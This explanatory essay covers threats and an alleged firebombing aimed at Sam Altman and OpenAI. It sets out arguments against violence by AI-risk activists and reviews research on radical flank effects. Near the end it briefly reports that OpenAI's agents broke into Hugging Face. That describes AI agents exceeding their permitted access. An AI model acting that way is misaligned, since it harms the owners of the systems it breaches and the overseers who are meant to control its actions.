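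In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the company's San Francisco offices and murder people. Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of Stop AI's leaders in an internal dispute, during which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. At least one AI safety advocate phoned AI companies to warn their security teams about him.

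Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, so no court had tested the allegations against him.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. It started a fire at an outside gate, which security staff put out. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he had told guards there that he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. No one was injured in either incident.

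He faces eight state charges, including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard (Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*). The charges carry 19 years to life in prison (Associated Press report in Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026)). Federal prosecutors separately charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm (HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026)). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

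Prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and carried a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and threatened AI executives. They quote him as writing that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best" in KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. She also said he had publicly supported peaceful ways of addressing the danger from AI, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

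His documented links to the protest groups are slight. PauseAI says he was never a member but joined its public forum on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group says one was flagged as "ambiguous". In December 2025 he wrote there that it was close to midnight and time to act. Stop AI says he also joined its online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after he was told it would.

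The two sides disagree about how far mental illness explains what happened. Ward told the court that he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. His parents said they had been trying to get him effective treatment. The prosecutor answered that Ward had planned the attack for weeks, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report before handing it over. In May Judge Kenneth Wine refused to release Ward. He found clear and convincing evidence that Ward was a danger to the public, but accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill. The bail ruling did not decide whether Ward is guilty.

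In July the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution so the defendant can get treatment. Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for now. She also said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were also investigating whether he had help, which remains unproven.

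A shooting near Altman's home two days after the fire was a separate incident that occurred while Moreno-Gama was in custody. It would be wrong to count it as a second attack by an AI pessimist without evidence of that motive.

### Why violence would not stop AI

Yudkowsky set out his case against private violence a few days after the fire. He argued that a ban on superintelligence has to cover every country, and that attacking one executive or company would not bring that about. If the head of Google DeepMind decided the work was too dangerous and tried to close the laboratory, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it could no longer use.

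On Yudkowsky's view, stopping 5% of AI research would only slightly delay the point at which a superintelligence kills everyone. In many other causes, a small success does a small amount of good. An activist who prevents one coal-fired power station, for example, leaves the world very slightly cooler than it would otherwise be.

An attack might buy a little useful time, but *playing to one's outs*, in the card player's sense, also requires considering what the attack would do to the other outs. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, which appeared before the attack on Altman's home, lists many ways violence could increase the danger. Frightened executives might rush development, hoping that a technological lead would make them safe. Companies could cite security as a reason to cancel outside audits and keep more of their research secret. Colleagues might see an employee who raised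 concerns as a threat, so the people best placed to notice a problem would no longer be listened to. Officials would cancel meetings with anyone associated with the attackers, and China's government, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, might refuse to deal with the movement.

These harms should matter most to people who think they have nothing to lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pessimist puts humanity's chance of survival at 5%, and that four of those five percentage points depend on governments agreeing to halt AI. If an attack made that agreement one-twentieth less likely, it would lower the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points. To make up for this, the attack would have to delay AI long enough to raise the chance of survival by the same amount in some other way. A few weeks of disruption at one company would hardly do that while its rivals carried on.

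One commenter objected that *Rejecting Violence* considered only attacks on people, not on equipment, and underrated how long small groups have held out against powerful states. But such a group might survive without achieving its aims, since a damaged company can rebuild behind better security, with public sympathy and probably government help. The same commenter doubted that a violent splinter group would discredit other AI safety advocates, since radical environmentalists seem to have done little harm to the mainstream climate movement. This objection is stronger and partly testable.

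Another commenter complained that people who favour violence were unlikely to turn up and correct the argument, so its mistakes would go unnoticed. The author had asked two AI systems to look for errors, but did not add the strongest case for the other side, for fear that somebody would quote it out of context. That precaution is understandable, but the list of eighteen harms is less persuasive than it looks, because the author did not try to estimate any of them. Several overlap, and some may never happen. The argument from replacement is the strongest, because it would hold even if violence had no effect on anyone's reputation.

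People trying to understand the attacker suggested two other motives. He might have hoped to make running an AI company less attractive or, as the words prosecutors quote suggest, to prove that he was sincere. Violence is a poor signal of sincerity because onlookers can just as easily read it as a sign of madness. Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters also showed conviction, without threatening anyone else's life.

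### "If you really believed it"

For years some opponents of AI regulation have told pessimists that if they sincerely expected everyone to die, they would be attacking AI companies. They sometimes mean this as an accusation of insincerity, and sometimes as an argument that the danger cannot be real because belief in it would justify terrible things.

The second version is a fallacy, because whether a superintelligence would kill people depends on how such machines work, not on whether people who believe in the danger might behave badly.

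The accusation of insincerity assumes that a desperate person must think violence is useful. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a parent whose child has terminal cancer. Killing puppies will not cure the child, however certain the parent is of the diagnosis, and the cruelty of the act does not make it effective. One reader objected that the example misses how an attacker reasons, because Altman is connected to AI, while puppies have nothing to do with cancer. A fairer comparison might be a parent who attacks the owner of one cigarette company. The owner bears some of the blame, but the attack does not help the child.

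Yudkowsky also points to the 1940s, when many people feared that nuclear weapons would spread until a war destroyed civilisation. They worked on treaties and inspections rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity, and those measures slowed the spread far more than the gloomiest forecasts had predicted. The precedent is less comforting than he makes it sound, because the agreements came after Hiroshima and mostly after the Cuban missile crisis. It still shows that people who believe in a mortal danger can choose a slow remedy.

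He tells anyone stung by the taunt that people who want AI to advance quickly would fear violence if they thought it could stop them. Some of them openly invite it, which suggests that they expect to benefit from it.

A few people in AI safety were uneasy that the discussion focused so much on whether violence works. If ineffectiveness were the only objection, anyone who believed they had found an exception would be free to act, and the unilateralist's curse implies that the person most likely to believe this is the one who has made the largest mistake. Yudkowsky denies that it is the only objection. He has argued since 2008 that people should follow rules such as the one against murder even when they seem to have found a good reason to break them, because human minds are so good at producing such reasons. This argument and the argument that violence doesn't work support each other, but a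 person in psychosis may be unable to follow either, which limits what any essay can achieve.

### Whether talk of extinction is to blame

After the attack, critics blamed the people who warn of extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that when prominent figures keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if a follower takes extreme action. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but argues that apocalyptic language can radicalise young and anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. She also says the November lockdown had been a warning.

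Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against lumping together people who want to destroy technology by force and those who want a pause or new rules. He thinks dismissing people's concerns about AI can feed resentment. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about the machines disrupting their lives.

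Pessimists also reply that AI executives have used the same language. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he and the heads of other leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction risk. After the attack on his home, he wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were "justified", though he also suggested that a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker* that week might have played a part. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* notes that people inside the industry already knew this.

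Executives also use such language, which shows that protesters are not alone in the belief, but not that the language is harmless. If repeating a frightening message is dangerous, it is dangerous whoever repeats it. The better defence is that the warning may be true. If a society banned discussion of any danger that a disturbed person might react to, it could not discuss pandemics or nuclear war either.

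Some of the violent rhetoric that the AI industry's supporters complained about may have come from their own side. Obsolete describes an investigation in which the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, connected an X account called "John Doomer" to Build American AI. Build American AI is the sister group of Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry. Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, the account replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. Nothing suggests that Moreno-Gama saw the post.

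Weiss-Blatt's causal claim is hard to test. The document prosecutors describe uses the vocabulary of extinction, so the ideas evidently shaped the alleged plan. If the defendant was also psychotic, both the ideas and the illness could have contributed, since illness may lead someone to act on an idea that other people hold peacefully. Careful leadership would not eliminate the risk either. If a million people believed that AI would probably kill everyone, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of attacking someone in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 63%.

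Leaders can still influence the odds of violence, but Stop AI had split over how to do so. Yakko, whom its members elected leader in October 2025, wanted more hopeful messages than Kirchner did, and thought the disagreement had left Kirchner feeling betrayed and scared. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's current leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters even more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

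### What experiments show about radical wings

The belief that violence discredits a movement is so widespread that people seldom check it. Social scientists study part of the question as the radical flank effect, which is how a movement's extreme wing affects support for its moderate wing. The effect can be positive or negative, and the evidence is more mixed than most of the essays against violence suggest.

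In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff had people read about protests of varying severity. Extreme actions, such as blocking a motorway or vandalising property, reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. The movements included animal rights campaigners and opponents of abortion, and the participants' politics made little difference to the results. In an earlier experiment with 800 people, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that violence by anti-racist protesters lowered support for them and raised support for the white nationalists they opposed.

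Those studies mostly concerned the group that did the damage. In 2022 Simpson, Willer and Feinberg studied the effect on moderate groups in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always described the same way, and another group in its movement, which was sometimes radical. The moderate group won more support when the other group used radical tactics, which included property destruction and violence, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

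Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway for several days. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protests, and found that support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group of people who missed the protests, so other news may have contributed.

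In 2021, Orazani and colleagues combined many experiments on violent and nonviolent protest. Nonviolent protest improved attitudes to a cause by 0.25 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), so the average person who read about it was more favourable than about 60% of those who did not. The figure for violent protest was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12. On this evidence, violence loses the benefit of peaceful protest, but it is unclear whether it also worsens attitudes to the cause.

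Real violence has sometimes hurt movements much more. A riot broke out in Barcelona in 2016 during a survey, and Muñoz and Anduiza compared the people interviewed before it with those interviewed afterwards. Support for the 15-M movement, Spain's anti-austerity protesters, was 12 percentage points lower after the riot, and the fall was smallest among its core supporters. Omar Wasow estimated the effect of violent protests in the United States in 1968 by using differences in rainfall, since rain keeps people off the streets. He found that the protests probably moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans.

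None of these studies involved an attempt to murder a specific person for the sake of AI safety, and their positive results are the least likely to apply to one. Just Stop Oil blocked traffic and did not threaten anyone's life. Friends of the Earth had been famous for decades, so the public could easily tell the two groups apart. Few people know the difference between PauseAI and Stop AI, and moderates benefit from the contrast only if people see two separate groups. In the experiments that did include violence, participants read a few lines about it and had no reason to feel afraid. Pessimists also need more than public support. A politician may privately think a moderate group is more reasonable after an attack but still not want to be photographed with it.

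Research on organised violence supports the same conclusion, though its subjects are even less like a lone attacker. Chenoweth and Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Members of Stop AI used to cite their book. But most of the campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or win independence, which is different from campaigning for a technology treaty. Max Abrahms studied 28 groups that the US government classed as terrorist and found that they had achieved only 7% of their 42 policy aims. An individual with no organisation has nothing to bargain with, so he would presumably do worse.

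### Has the movement lost credibility?

No poll or policy change since April 2026 shows that the attack changed how people regard AI safety. The visible harms are smaller and more immediate. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and on landing she had to answer questions about a man she had never heard of. Some Stop AI members became anxious about their association with the case. The US attorney said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism, which is a small step towards the official suspicion that *Rejecting Violence* predicted.

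Its larger prediction, that a single violent act would probably brand the whole movement as extremist for good, has not come true so far. Five months after the fire, Coxon's warning drew more than 100 million views on X in a day. By then, politicians and executives were discussing the risk from AI more seriously, largely because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The attack may still have done harm. Support might have grown faster without it, and the news about Hugging Face would have hidden an effect of one or two percentage points. The attack injured nobody, and every prominent pessimist who spoke about it condemned it. If it had killed Altman or the guard, or if leading figures had made excuses for it, the public might have been much less forgiving. Yudkowsky thinks it reasonable for society to penalise a movement that seems to gain from violence, even when its leaders disown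 the attacker, because otherwise leaders could send assassins and then deny involvement.
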